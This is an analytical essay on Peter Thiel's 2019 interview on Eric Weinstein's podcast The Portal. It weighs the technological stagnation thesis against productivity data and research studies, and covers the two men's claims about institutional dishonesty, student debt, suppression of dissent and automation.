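# Peter Thiel and Eric Weinstein on The Portal (2019): stagnation, institutions and AI

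## Who took part, and what did they say had stagnated?

The American mathematician Eric Weinstein released the first episode of his interview podcast, *The Portal*, on 17 July 2019. His guest was Peter Thiel, who co-founded the payments company PayPal and was the first outside investor in Facebook. They talked for two hours and 52 minutes, according to The Portal Wiki's *Peter Thiel* (2019), which has the full transcript. They mainly discussed Thiel's claim, which he had been making for about a decade, that science and technology outside computing have advanced much more slowly since about 1973 than before. This is the stagnation thesis, and most of what they went on to say about universities, politics and violence depends on it.

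Weinstein, the host, was then managing director of Thiel Capital, Thiel's investment firm, and introduced Thiel as "my good friend and employer". He said they had "somewhat opposite politics". Thiel is a conservative who spoke for Donald Trump at the 2016 Republican convention. Weinstein, who described himself as coming from a fairly radical progressive background, voted for Bernie Sanders in that year's primaries. Neither man could remember appearing in public with the other before.

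Weinstein complained that people who interview Thiel spend so long on whether stagnation is real that they never get to its consequences. He wanted to presuppose it, and Thiel went along. As a result, the episode has plenty of examples of stagnation but rather little argument that it is real, and anyone who wants that argument has to go back to what Thiel had said before the episode.

### Where the thesis came from

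Thiel gave an early public version of the stagnation argument at Aspen in August 2011. McCullagh (2011), in *Peter Thiel thinks tech innovation has 'stalled'*, reported him as saying that progress overall had "stalled out" despite "insane progress" in computers. Thiel's essay *The End of the Future* followed in *National Review* on 3 October, according to The Stanford Review's *Is It the End of the Future*. In it he used economic figures as indirect evidence of technological progress, which nobody can measure directly. If technology were really advancing, he argued, people should be getting richer, and he thought they were not. Reason's *The Future Has Been Called Off, Says Venture Capitalist Peter Thiel* quotes his claim that real wages and incomes had broadly stagnated since 1973, the year oil prices quadrupled.

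Wang's *Why Is Peter Thiel Pessimistic About Technological Innovation?* notes that the famous slogan "We wanted flying cars, instead we got 140 characters" introduces the manifesto of Thiel's venture capital firm, Founders Fund. Thiel did not write the manifesto. *Peter Thiel vs the science fiction masters* (Virani, 2013) credits it to his partner Bruce Gibney. The manifesto, *What happened to the future?*, gives specific examples of stagnation. Putting a kilogram into orbit cost about $19,000, a price that had hardly changed since the 1960s. The trip from New York to London was getting longer for the first time since the Industrial Revolution. The number of new drugs each year had fallen well below its quarter-century average. The manifesto is also a pitch from a firm that hoped to make money by funding what other investors neglected, so it is likely to emphasize those areas.

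In *A Conversation with Peter Thiel* (2012), the political scientist Francis Fukuyama raised the computer boom as an objection to Thiel's view. Thiel answered that his claim was "not that there has been no technological progress, just deceleration". The economist Tyler Cowen, who dedicated his 2011 book *The Great Stagnation* to Thiel, held a similar view. But Cowen expected the stagnation to be temporary, and by 2020 he thought it was ending, according to the Hudson Institute.

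### Bits, atoms and bubbles

Thiel told Weinstein that the story of progress still seemed intact in 1968 but was somehow over by 1973. Weinstein put the break at 1972 to 1974 and found it "quite sharp". Thiel said progress has since continued in the world of bits (computers, software and the internet) but has been slow for about fifty years in the world of atoms, which includes energy, transport, medicine and materials. When he was a student at Stanford in the late 1980s, he said, almost every engineering subject except computer science turned out to be a bad one to enter. He also said that Silicon Valley has been working on the computer from *Star Trek*, but that we have nothing else from the show, such as the warp drive, the transporter or an end to scarcity.

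Weinstein asks people who doubt the stagnation to imagine a room without its screens and say how, apart from the design, they would know they were not in 1973.

The test illustrates the thesis well but is a poor way to check it. It removes the one class of object that both men agree has changed, and a living room hardly shows other changes, such as MRI scanners, safer cars or the cheap plane tickets that the Founders Fund manifesto mentions only to mock. Flying cars are also a weak yardstick, because a missing invention is evidence of stagnation only if somebody would have used it. Econlib quotes the economist Joshua Gans, who doubted that people want flying cars at all, since in a city they could not deliver the freedom they stand for.

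Americans in the 1960s may also have been less confident about the future than Thiel remembers. In a critique excerpted in Isegoria's *Peter Thiel Is Wrong About the Future* (2014), the writer Virginia Postrel pointed out that *Time* was warning in February 1961 that automation was wiping out jobs. At least nine episodes of the original *Star Trek* concerned threatening or out-of-control computers. These examples weaken the claim about the public mood, but not the claim about the actual pace of invention.

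Thiel argued that few people noticed how badly progress had slowed because bubbles hid it. If the economy had simply gone flat in 1970, he reasoned, everyone would have noticed. Instead there was a technology bubble in the 1990s, a housing bubble in the 2000s and, in his opinion, a government debt bubble in the 2010s. "Simplifying a lot", he counted the 1970s and 2000s as down and the 1980s and 1990s as up, with no net gain despite much excitement. He said California had larger swings than the rest of the country, and people there mistook the volatility for dynamism.

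Thiel contrasted this with the 1930s, when finance collapsed but technology advanced quickly in aviation, talking pictures, plastics and household appliances. He said that three times as many Americans had cars in 1939 as in 1929, but car registrations rose only about 13 percent, from about 23 million to about 26 million. They had roughly tripled in the decade before, from just under 7 million. The error exaggerates the contrast he was drawing, though his larger point about the inventions of the 1930s can stand without it.

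### Nature or culture

Thiel divides the possible causes of stagnation into "nature" and "culture." The nature explanation is that the useful discoveries ran out. The culture explanation is that there was plenty left to find, but society became bad at finding it or putting it to use.

Weinstein used quarks, whose discovery he dated to 1968, to argue that nature itself may be a cause of the stagnation. Learning that protons and neutrons have smaller parts changed our picture of matter enormously, but half a century later it had no apparent use in industry. Earlier physics had led to nuclear power and the semiconductor, and physicists had done much to found molecular biology. He suggested that we may have picked the low-hanging fruit in one orchard and not yet reached the next. Thiel was also pessimistic about physics. He said that quarks make no difference to chemistry, which is what matters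 on a human level.

He was less willing to blame nature for slow progress in biology. Scientists discovered the structure of DNA in 1953 and worked out the genetic code about ten years later, but Weinstein saw very little gene therapy as a result. He slightly understated the progress, since US regulators approved a gene therapy for an inherited form of blindness in 2017, but a 64-year wait still supports his point. Thiel granted that biology may be harder than physics. But he also thought that regulation was too heavy and research institutions too restrictive, and he suggested that biology attracts people who are less good at mathematics. Weinstein disagreed with that suggestion because many brilliant physicists had moved into biology. Thiel replied that the disciplines have since become too rigid for anyone to cross, which is part of his wider complaint about specialization and universities.

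In 2012, Thiel had sounded more certain that culture was to blame. He told Fukuyama that environmentalism had made people deeply suspicious of manipulating physical objects, and that governments had responded by restricting such work while leaving computing and finance alone, so talented students went into those fields instead. By 2019 he said he went "back and forth" between the two explanations, though he still believed that there was more room to advance in the world of atoms and that "we just have chosen not to".

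Late in the episode Thiel added another cultural cause, the loss of a motive. He said that much of the twentieth century's science had served war, but by 1970 the superpowers had enough bombs and rockets to destroy the world ten or twenty times over, and it made no sense to work eighty hours a week building more. In a later interview with the Hoover Institution he leaned towards a related idea, that people let technology slow down because it frightened them.

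Thiel thinks the two possible causes, limits in nature and a failing culture, each produce the symptoms of the other. A culture that depends on discoveries will decline if nature has few left to offer, but a culture already in decline will also make nature look exhausted. So a sclerotic research agency or an empty drug pipeline is little evidence of which came first. A field where one of the causes was weak would help separate them, and computing comes close by Thiel's own account, since regulators mostly left it alone.

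### The productivity record to 2019

When Weinstein asked why people are so hard to persuade, Thiel turned first to the data on productivity, or output per hour worked. For American businesses outside farming, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Average annual rate of change of productivity growth* gives productivity growth of 2.8 percent a year from 1947 to 1973 and 1.2 percent from 1973 to 1979. Growth then stayed around 1.4 or 1.5 percent until 1995 and rose to 2.5 percent and then 3.0 percent in the next two five-year periods. It averaged 1.4 percent from 2007 to 2019, according to the bureau's *Nonfarm business sector labor productivity grew 1.9 percent in 2019*. Output per hour doubles in about 25 years at 2.8 percent growth and in about 50 years at 1.4 percent.

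The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contributions to labor productivity growth* divides the growth by source. Some of it comes from giving workers more capital, such as machines and software, and some from a more educated and experienced workforce. Economists call the remainder multifactor or total factor productivity and use it as a rough gauge of technology and efficiency. All figures are in percent a year, and some rows don't add up exactly because of rounding.

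| Period | Output per hour | Remainder | From capital | From workforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1948–60 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 1960–73 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 1973–81 | 1.1 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 1981–97 | 1.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 1997–2005 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| 2005–18 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The remainder accounts for all of the fall after 1973. It dropped from 2.0 percent to zero, while capital contributed slightly more than before. Someone who held the stagnation thesis would have predicted this.

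The years from 1997 to 2005 don't fit the stagnation thesis well. Output per hour grew faster than in the supposed golden age, and the remainder grew as fast as it had in the 1950s. Thiel could reply that he had always made an exception for the world of bits, and that this burst came from there. But the burst ended before the first iPhone went on sale, and during the years of smartphones and social media the remainder grew by only 0.4 percent a year. On that reading, the table shows less progress from computing than Thiel allowed.

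The growth figures depend on how the years are grouped. Reason's review of the 2011 essay gave total factor productivity growth by decade as 1.9 percent in the 1960s, 0.9 in the 1970s, 1.1 in the 1980s, 1.3 in the 1990s and 0.7 in the 2000s. The boom nearly disappears from these figures because it spans two decades. Statisticians also chose 1973 as a boundary, and a sudden break and a gradual decline can produce the same period averages, so these tables don't establish that the change was as sharp as Weinstein felt it was. The tables also don't fit Thiel's sequence of up and down decades. Productivity grew slowly in the 1980s, which he counted as up, and quickly in the first half of the 2000s, which he counted as down. His decades seem to follow the financial markets. Output per hour rose in every period, so "net flat" is much too strong.

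Thiel acknowledged that people argue about the accuracy of the data. To calculate real output, statisticians have to strip out inflation, and the Congressional Research Service's *Productivity Growth* (2025) explains why this is difficult when products are new or improving quickly. The resulting error can go in either direction. But to account for the whole slowdown, the statistics would have to understate annual growth by about 1.4 percentage points more than they did before 1973, when statisticians also had to deal with new products such as television and jet travel.

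The productivity figures provide almost no evidence on whether nature or culture is to blame. The remainder is the growth left after counting capital and labor, so it includes every error in those counts, along with the effects of changes in competition, trade and management. The Congressional Research Service lists uneven innovation, the 2008 financial crisis, barriers to competition and an aging population among the explanations for the long slowdown. Sprague (2021), in *The U.S. productivity slowdown*, examined the period since 2005 industry by industry and still called the slowdown "the most profound economic mystery" of its time, in a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *The US Productivity Slowdown After 2005* (2021). About a third of that later slowdown, measured against the boom before it, came from weaker growth in capital per hour, which points to investment at least as much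 as to discovery.

### Are discoveries getting harder to make?

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and colleagues addressed the question more directly by comparing the growth of an output with the number of researchers working to improve it. They found that research productivity in the American economy as a whole halves about every 13 years, so the number of researchers must keep rising to sustain growth. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Sustaining that doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

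Thiel had offered a cruder version in 2012, when he told Fukuyama that the world had a hundred times as many scientists as in 1920 and that each produced less. He blamed politics, saying that scientists now had to win grants and please committees, and that few great scientists are also great politicians. A fall in output per scientist can't by itself confirm this, because it could result from harder problems as well as from institutions wasting people's time.

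The chip figure is more informative because it comes from the field that Thiel thinks escaped stagnation. (Chip factories deal in atoms as much as steel mills do, which suggests that his division between bits and atoms is loose.) If each researcher achieved less and less even there, overregulation cannot be the only cause. The simplest reading is that the problems got harder, which supports nature as an explanation. Falling research productivity is also different from stagnation, since chips kept improving for decades while companies paid for ever more people to improve them.

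In *Papers and Patents Are Becoming Less Disruptive over Time*, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk (2023) instead analysed citations to 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. A paper's score moves towards 1 if later authors cite it but ignore the work it built on, which means it has displaced that work. The score moves towards −1 if they cite both, which means the paper has consolidated the earlier work. Average scores fell steeply in all the broad fields the study covered.

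Vincent Holst, Andres Algaba, Floriano Tori and colleagues traced much of this fall to flaws in the data in *Dataset Artefacts Are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024). A paper whose database entry lists no references gets the top score once anyone cites it, because the database shows no older work that later authors could have cited alongside it. Many of these entries are simply missing their references, and such gaps are more common among older papers. Park, Leahey and Funk replied in 2025 that a significant decline remains without these papers. They may be right, but the size of the decline is now disputed, and citation habits have changed so much since 1945 that even an undisputed decline would be weak evidence about discovery itself. Of the measures discussed here, this one gives the weakest support for the stagnation thesis.

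### Is the idea of progress too narrow?

Another criticism targets Thiel's idea of progress rather than the numbers. *Flying Cars, AI, and Peter Thiel's Myth of Stagnation*, a July 2025 academic response to a later Thiel interview, accuses him of expecting single, dramatic, physical breakthroughs. It says that most inventions combine things that already exist, as the smartphone combined telephony, microprocessors, GPS and the internet, and that small gains add up until they change a whole system. It also argues that bits and atoms are not separate worlds, because digital tools reshape physical industries, from logistics to drug discovery.

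This argument is reasonable as history, and it explains how slow growth can come before fast growth. It is a weak reply to Thiel, because it would fit almost any productivity record and the essay offers no measurements. By 2019 computers had had several decades to transform the physical industries, and the American figures show one strong eight-year rise. This assessment does not cover the years since 2020.

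Despite its title, the essay also concedes that the United States struggles to build high-speed rail and new nuclear plants, and that where stagnation exists, it is "less technological than institutional". Thiel would class institutional causes as cultural. He and Weinstein went further than the essay, arguing that the institutions responsible have strong reasons to hide the stagnation.

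## Why did they think institutions mislead and silence dissent?

Weinstein said that almost all "our institutions are now pathological", and Thiel suggested the word "sociopathic". In the transcript on The Portal Wiki, they blamed incentives rather than a takeover by bad people. Institutions had made promises they could keep only if growth continued, and then growth slowed. Leaders stood to lose money, recruits and prestige if they admitted this, so they kept making the promises. Members could show they belonged by praising the system, and anyone who described its real condition became a threat.

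### Promises that need growth

Weinstein calls the first step an embedded growth obligation. People build a structure into an institution while it is growing, and the structure works only if the growth continues. The Portal Wiki's *Embedded Growth Obligations* gives pension plans, Social Security and corporate ladders as examples, and dates Weinstein's first public use of the idea to January 2017. It also names a forerunner, the historian of science Derek de Solla Price, who noticed in 1961 that science was growing exponentially and could not keep doing so. Thiel had seen a version of this problem at a New York law firm, where partners hired associates who hoped to become partners and hire associates of their own.

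Weinstein thinks research universities have the steepest growth obligation of all. Suppose each professor trains ten students over a career, and all ten want to be professors. If the number of posts is fixed, only one can succeed. For all ten to succeed, the number of posts would have to grow tenfold every generation, or about 8 percent a year over thirty years. At that rate, 100,000 professors would become 100 million in three generations. At 2 percent a year, the number of posts would rise by only about 80 percent in thirty years, and fewer than two of the ten students would get one.

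This arithmetic is a problem for part of Weinstein's account. He blames the slowdown of the early 1970s, but slower growth only made the trouble come sooner. The American economy has never sustained 8 percent growth for a generation, so a system with these ratios could not have lasted anyway.

The ratio of ten is fairly realistic. Richard Larson, Navid Ghaffarzadegan and Yi Xue estimated in *Too Many PhD Graduates or Too Few Academic Job Openings* (2014) that an American engineering professor produces 7.8 new PhDs over a career. If the number of posts stays constant, about one in eight of those graduates can become a professor.

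Thiel's own example was the economics department at Stanford. A friend who taught there told him that about 30 students start a PhD each year and that three or four get a good academic position. The friend also said that the faculty privately agree on the top three or four after the first year, and that the ranking never changes, although the degree takes six to eight years. "We're pretending to be kind to people and we're actually being cruel," Thiel said. If the story is accurate, it is the clearest case of deception in the interview, because the professors would be withholding something they knew. But it is one friend's account, and Thiel didn't say what counts as a good position. An economist who goes to a central bank or a technology company hasn't necessarily failed.

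### Why nobody resets the promise

Thiel thought honest institutions were possible. A university could tell applicants that most PhD students don't become professors, admit fewer students and shorten the degree. A law firm could keep promoting the same share of associates and pay its partners less.

Weinstein doubted that such a university would survive. A dishonest rival could keep advertising the old dream and use its prestige to take the best students, so honesty would be a "self-extinguishing strategy" unless someone enforced truth in advertising. Thiel first said "I don't know", then said that an institution is better off having told the truth when it comes out, and that the dishonesty could work only as long as everybody took part. This is a weak reply, because an honest university may have to wait decades for the truth to come out, and Thiel admitted that he found it mysterious how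 long the pretense had lasted.

A better answer comes from law, Thiel's old profession. After a wave of criticism and lawsuits, the American Bar Association made law schools publish more detailed figures on their graduates' jobs. First-year enrollment fell by more than a quarter between 2010 and 2015, though the poor job market was part of the reason. Still, the law-school pyramid shrank in public without collapsing, under rules close to Weinstein's truth-in-advertising program.

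Individuals also keep quiet because whoever starts an honest conversation looks like a loser, even though everyone would gain from it. Thiel said that of the 20,000 people who move to Los Angeles each year to become movie stars, about 20 make it. A newcomer who complains that nobody is hiring sounds like a failure, while one who says that every door is opening sounds like a future star. Similarly, a young professor who calls the tenure system perfectly meritocratic is hinting that he expects to get tenure.

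The argument explains why praise from insiders is poor evidence that a system works. It doesn't show that the system is failing, because people in a healthy institution would praise it too. One of Weinstein's examples also suggests that insiders can speak candidly with little penalty. He cited a column in which the economist Paul Krugman described the elite case for ever-freer trade as something of a scam. Weinstein took this as a sign that insiders had known all along, but Krugman said it under his own name at *The New York Times* and kept his job.

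### Specialists, polymaths and the Laughlin story

Thiel argued that extreme specialization makes exaggeration easier. He said that Goethe could understand just about everything in 1800, and that the mathematician David Hilbert could still understand almost all of mathematics in 1900. Today, he argued, only string theorists can judge string theory, and only cancer researchers can judge whether they are about to cure cancer. Thiel concluded that outsiders should be suspicious, because work that is harder to evaluate is presumably easier to lie about.

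That is a fair reason to check, but it also weakens Thiel's position. If outsiders lack the authority to judge how cancer research is going, so does Thiel when he says it is going badly. Specialists also have rivals in their own field who would gain from exposing them, and outsiders can test some of their claims without expertise, such as by checking whether patients live longer.

Thiel said that polymaths could compare fields and notice that little was happening in any of them. He thought that this made them "very, very dangerous" and that universities therefore had an unwritten rule against them. A computer scientist who admitted an interest in music or the Hebrew Bible would seem unserious about computer science. University presidents are supposed to speak for the whole, but they must persuade governments and alumni to keep giving money. Thiel added that a healthy system can tolerate wild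 dissent, while an unhealthy one cannot.

Thiel's main example was Robert Laughlin, a Stanford physicist who shared the 1998 Nobel Prize and had taught a friend of Thiel's in the late 1990s. As Thiel told it, Laughlin had the "supreme delusion" that a Nobel Prize gave him total academic freedom. He became convinced that colleagues were wasting public money on fake research, and started by investigating the biology department. Thiel said the result was a catastrophe in which Laughlin's graduate students couldn't get PhDs and he "no longer got funding".

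No public source, including Laughlin himself, appears to corroborate this story, and some of the record fits it poorly. *Magnetic Instability in Strongly Correlated Superconductors*, a 2003 paper by Bernevig, Laughlin and Santiago, credits a US Department of Energy contract for supporting the work, and Bernevig held a Stanford graduate fellowship. The contract may have been a laboratory's rather than Laughlin's own, so he could still have lost personal grants. Academic Tree's *Robert B. Laughlin*, part of a genealogy of researchers that users can edit, lists a graduate student of his at Stanford in 2001. He was president of KAIST, a leading Korean science university, from 2004 to 2006, and Stanford University's *Robert Laughlin* still lists him as holding an endowed chair. A quarrel may have hurt some of his students, but it did not end in total ruin.

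Weinstein added the physicist Julian Schwinger, another Nobel laureate, who fell out of favor when he tried to rebuild quantum field theory on a new basis. The biologist Jeffrey Hall, who shared a Nobel Prize in 2017, had left research after running out of money. Quartz's *A 2017 Nobel laureate says he left science* quotes his charge that entitlement had sunk into "institutional corruption". Hall's case shows that a great scientist can lose support, but he doesn't say in the article that anyone cut him off for speaking out.

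A later scandal at Stanford offers evidence both for and against the claim that institutions silence dissent. Theo Baker, a teenage student journalist, investigated research papers by the university's president, Marc Tessier-Lavigne, who announced his resignation in July 2023. This suggests that a student's reporting could bring down the head of the institution. But according to the Free Speech Project's *Stanford president, after resignation, continues withdrawing scientific papers tainted by research misconduct*, Baker said that some sources for the most serious allegations would not speak to the university's panel without a guarantee of anonymity, which it did not give, so they evidently thought speaking openly was risky.

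### Student debt

Thiel said that American student debt "pays for $1.6 trillion worth of lies." He argued that the more students borrow, the harder universities must insist that the degree is worth it. He put the total at $300 billion in 2000 and $1.6 to $1.7 trillion in 2019. The 2019 figure agrees with the Federal Reserve's, but the 2000 figure is probably too high, since the New York Fed counted only about $240 billion in early 2003. If so, the debt grew even faster than he said.

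Weinstein said that borrowers lost the ability to clear student loans through bankruptcy in 2005, and Thiel agreed. That date is right for most private loans, but government-backed loans make up more than nine-tenths of the total. Congress began restricting bankruptcy relief on those in 1976, and in 1998 it stopped letting borrowers clear them after a waiting period. A court can still cancel the debt if repayment would cause "undue hardship", a difficult standard to meet. Thiel was right that the government can take part of a retired defaulter's Social Security.

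He worried most about a graduate who starts out owing $100,000 and has to choose a safe, uncreative profession to repay it. Few people leave college owing that much. Members of the class of 2019 who had borrowed for a bachelor's degree owed about $29,000 on average, and most people with six-figure debts went on to graduate or professional school.

Thiel proposed letting borrowers clear student debt in bankruptcy and making the university pay part of it. He called this the more right-wing answer, and contrasted it with the left-wing one of having the public take over the debt. His proposal would also help with Weinstein's problem of the honest university, because a college that oversold its degrees would have to pay part of the debt its graduates couldn't repay. But colleges might respond by turning away poorer applicants, who are more likely to default.

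Thiel had already tried a private alternative, the Thiel Fellowship, which pays young people, at first $100,000 each, to skip or leave college and pursue their own projects. He called it extremely successful but "not scalable", because it works by being as hard to get into as a top university. That selectivity may be much of what employers pay for. He also conceded that going to an elite university probably still makes sense for an individual, though going to the hundredth-best probably doesn't.

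Weinstein proposed an exam that would let anyone prove they knew as much as, say, a Harvard chemistry graduate. Thiel loved the idea but expected people who already had the degree to resist it, because it would make their degrees less special.

### Preference falsification

The economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for misstating one's preferences in public because of social pressure. Thiel applied it to Silicon Valley, which he called a one-party state. He distinguished one-party states where everybody happens to agree from those where 85 percent believe something and the other 15 percent pretend to. An observer would hear the same unanimous opinion in both, so Thiel treats near-total agreement as a warning. In his view, if 70 or 80 percent of people believe something, they are probably right, but at 99.99 percent the wisdom of crowds has turned into "North Korean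 insanity".

Kuran's theory also explains why opinion can appear to change overnight. Suppose ten people privately oppose a government. The first will protest alone, the second will join once one person has protested, the third once two have, and so on until all ten are protesting. But if the second person is slightly more timid and waits for two protesters, nobody joins the first, even though all ten have the same private opinion as before. This is why Weinstein recommended the theory to anyone who doesn't want to be surprised by revolutions.

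Thiel's evidence came from the 2016 election. About a week before the vote, a prominent Silicon Valley investor told him he was voting for Trump but telling people he supported Gary Johnson, the Libertarian candidate. Thiel noted that Johnson's support had collapsed late in the race and thought all of it had gone to Trump. He wondered whether those voters had been lying or had changed their minds.

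In the secret ballot, Trump won about 21 percent of the vote in Santa Clara County, the heart of Silicon Valley. That minority was at least as large as the one Thiel described, but we can't tell from the count how many of them hid their views. Nationally, the evidence points more towards voters changing their minds than hiding their support. In *An Evaluation of 2016 Election Polls in the U.S.*, the American Association for Public Opinion Research (2017) attributed the polling errors mainly to late deciders and to state polls that included too many college graduates. It found little sign that voters had concealed their support for Trump.

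Self-censorship in general is better documented. James Gibson and Joseph Sutherland, in *Keeping Your Mouth Shut*, found that the share of Americans who did not feel free to speak their minds rose from 13 percent in 1954, during the McCarthy era, to 40 percent in 2019. This supports Thiel's view that the problem had worsened. However, keeping quiet differs from professing a false belief, and these surveys concern opinions in general, so they don't show that people privately believed the stagnation thesis and were afraid to say so.

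### Distraction theories

Political correctness mattered a lot to both men, and Thiel connected it to their worries about technology. He thought that if people can't even say which presidential candidate they like, they certainly won't have an open debate about string theory. He also suspected that quarrels over political correctness work like a "hypnotic magic trick" that draws attention away from stagnation.

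Thiel said the left is distracted by identity politics, which focuses on parts of the country instead of the whole, and the right by American exceptionalism, the doctrine that the United States is unique. He compared exceptionalism to a strict monotheism in which God is so different from everything else that nobody can say anything about him. If no other country is comparable, nobody has to ask why American subways cost so much to build or why American students owe so much. Thiel believed the right had begun to move past its distraction and hoped the left would do the same.

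Both traditions are much older than 1973, so neither began as a cover for stagnation. They could still persist for that reason, but showing this would require evidence that people who stopped arguing about identity started to think about productivity, and Thiel gave none. The disputes also concern practical matters, such as who gets hired or how the police treat people, which is enough to keep them going.

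Weinstein's version is more plausible. He suggested that people who think growth is over will see a seat on a company's board as a place "at a trough", and will care more about which groups get the seats than about who would do the job best. In this version stagnation causes the quarrel directly, so the explanation doesn't require anyone to be distracted. If it is right, such disputes should be fiercer in industries and regions that have stopped growing, which researchers could test.

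### Is silence evidence of suppression?

Weinstein extended the argument in The Portal Wiki's *Slipping the DISC* (2020), a solo episode released six months after the interview. There he detailed an idea he had first raised three episodes earlier, the Distributed Idea Suppression Complex, his term for a loose collection of practices that protect institutions from individuals who make valid points. His examples include peer review, quality control, shadow banning and mob shaming. The Portal Wiki's *The Distributed Idea Suppression Complex (The DISC)* stresses that nobody controls it from the center. The idea is linked to growth obligations because a pyramid needs new recruits at the bottom, so bad news must not reach them.

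The obvious objection to the theory is that almost any outcome fits it, since both rejection and silence count as suppression. Weinstein and his brother Bret, a biologist, said they had spent over 20 years trying to interest people in a flaw in laboratory mice that they thought undermined drug safety testing. P2P Foundation's *Eric and Brett Weinstein on the Distributed Idea Suppression Complex* describes the silence they met from medicine and the media as what Eric named the DISC. But editors also ignore ideas that are wrong, minor or badly explained. The definition of the DISC also includes stories that anyone can find but that have no practical effect, which makes the theory even harder to test.

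The best reply is to look for cases where a powerful figure disappears for reasons unrelated to the merit of anyone's ideas, rather than count silence as evidence for either side. Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin did this in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). They compared the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with similar fields whose stars lived on. After a death, the star's collaborators published much less in the field. Other scientists published about 8 percent more, and their additional papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. Many of these authors were new to the field.

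So eminent scientists keep some good work out while they are alive, which supports Weinstein. But few of the stars controlled journals or grants when they died. Outsiders seem mostly to have been reluctant to challenge them, and the stars' close colleagues could also make a field hard to enter. This exclusion is distributed and uncoordinated, as Weinstein says, but its average effect is modest, and the study gives no reason to think that growth obligations cause it. The study also can't show whether a particular neglected idea, such as the one about the mice, is right.

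### The forecasts

Thiel predicted in 2019 that the official story would give way in "two years to five years to decade", and admitted he had been "very wrong" about such timing before. By late 2026 he was partly right about trust. Gallup found that the share of Americans with high confidence in higher education fell from 57 percent in 2015 to 36 percent in 2023, before recovering to 42 percent in 2025. Nocera (2026) wrote in The Free Press that scientists were above reproach for decades but no longer are.

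People have lost that trust for reasons other than Thiel's, though. Stanford Law School's *Private Universities in the Public Interest* says that universities face "great criticism now" because Americans have come to expect them to solve social problems, which has little to do with slow technological progress. The critics are also no longer all outsiders. In Times Higher Education's *Reproducibility ‘crisis’ in US science ‘overblown’, says Nobelist* (2025), the neuroscientist Thomas Südhof, who had two papers retracted over irregular images, was answering President Trump's charge that science is in crisis. An opinion the president states publicly is hard to describe as suppressed. Thiel expected the story of rapid progress to fail, but the AI boom has made it more popular than it was in 2019.

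Thiel said he would bet on the student debt system breaking within "a decade, not a century", or by 2029. The system has come under strain. The government paused payments on most federal loans from March 2020 until the autumn of 2023, and the Supreme Court struck down President Biden's plan for mass cancellation in June 2023. A budget law of July 2025 capped new federal borrowing by graduate students from July 2026 and cut off loans to programs whose graduates earn too little. The House version would have made colleges cover part of their former students' unpaid loans, which is close to what Thiel proposed, but the Senate removed that provision. The New York Fed still counted $1.65 trillion of student debt in the autumn of 2025.

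## What did Thiel say about computing, automation and AI?

Thiel was an early investor in OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, but he did not tell Weinstein that AI would end the stagnation. In the transcript on The Portal Wiki, he called computing the big exception to slow progress but never named AI as the next frontier. He said there was "more space on the frontier than just in this world of bits", meaning that physical technologies could be advancing too. When Weinstein asked near the end which subjects he would most like to bring back into institutions, Thiel named basic science and spoke of his interest in life extension.

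Thiel also doubted that computing was healthy. The iPhone looked the same as it had seven or eight years earlier, he said, and self-driving cars were further off than people had expected. People in Silicon Valley had grown angry and gloomy even though technology shares were far above their dot-com peak. He thought this was because they look ahead and could no longer tell whether their companies would be worth much more in five or ten years.

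A phone's shape revealed little about what was happening in software. Neither Thiel nor Weinstein mentioned the transformer, the neural network design behind today's chatbots, which Google researchers had published in 2017, or GPT-2, a language model OpenAI had announced five months before the episode.

### Why Thiel thought automation was oversold

Weinstein brought up automation because he feared that machine learning would leave the "median individual" unable to make a decent living in the market. Thiel answered, "I don't see the automation happening at all". He considers automation and productivity growth the same question. If machines take over work, each remaining hour of human work should yield more output, as it did when farms and factories mechanized. But productivity growth was weak in 2019, even though unemployment of only about 3.6 percent should have given employers enormous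 incentives to get more out of each worker.

Thiel thought the jobs people now do might be the explanation. Most Americans work in services that are hard to automate, and he gave waiters, yoga instructors, nurses and kindergarten teachers as examples. An industry's contribution to overall productivity growth is roughly its own productivity growth multiplied by its share of the economy. Thiel used a hypothetical in which manufacturing productivity grows by 5 percent a year. That adds 3 percentage points to overall growth if manufacturing is 60 percent of the economy, but only 1 point if it is 20 percent. Economists call a version of this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s.

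Thiel's figures for manufacturing's share of the economy are only illustrative. Manufacturing was a little over a quarter of American output at its peak in the 1950s and about 11 percent in 2019, so 5 percent growth in manufacturing would have added about 1.4 percentage points to economic growth in the 1950s and half a point in 2019.

This calculation weakens the stagnation thesis, because productivity is the measure Thiel says he always points to. If overall growth can drop by 2 points while factories innovate as fast as ever, weak productivity growth is not in itself evidence of weak innovation. But the move into services can't explain the whole slowdown, because manufacturing's share shrank gradually over decades, while productivity growth more than halved around 1973.

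Weinstein agreed that people had oversold automation. But he said machine learning had shown how much human work doesn't need artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine that can do more or less anything a person can. A neural network trained for one narrow task is often good enough. He suggested that retail jobs were vulnerable. Thiel agreed but doubted that the total effect was large. He said word processors had made typing less of a skill, yet it wasn't clear that companies had fewer executive assistants than they used to have secretaries.

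Weinstein's point counters the view that jobs are safe until machines match people at everything, but it doesn't answer Thiel, because narrow automation should also raise output per hour. A better objection is that a machine can replace a worker while being barely cheaper or better. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call such inventions "so-so" technologies. They can put people out of work while hardly changing the productivity figures, so Thiel's test could miss a good deal of harm.

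### Should a basic income wait for growth?

Their disagreement mattered for policy because some people in Silicon Valley were proposing a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. Thiel accepted that people would probably need to have "a serious conversation" about a basic income if robots could do everything humans do. But he wanted to see the productivity gains first, joking that even a Marxist thinks capitalists have to produce things before anyone can redistribute them. Without automation, he argued, a basic income would "just blow up the economy".

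Weinstein wanted to combine "hyper-capitalism", which would have far fewer rules, with "hyper-socialism" for people who could no longer earn enough to start a family. He had discussed this with Andrew Yang, who was then running for president on a promise of $1,000 a month for every adult. Thiel said he was fine with doing both in parallel, and that sustained growth of 3 percent a year would leave much more room for social programs.

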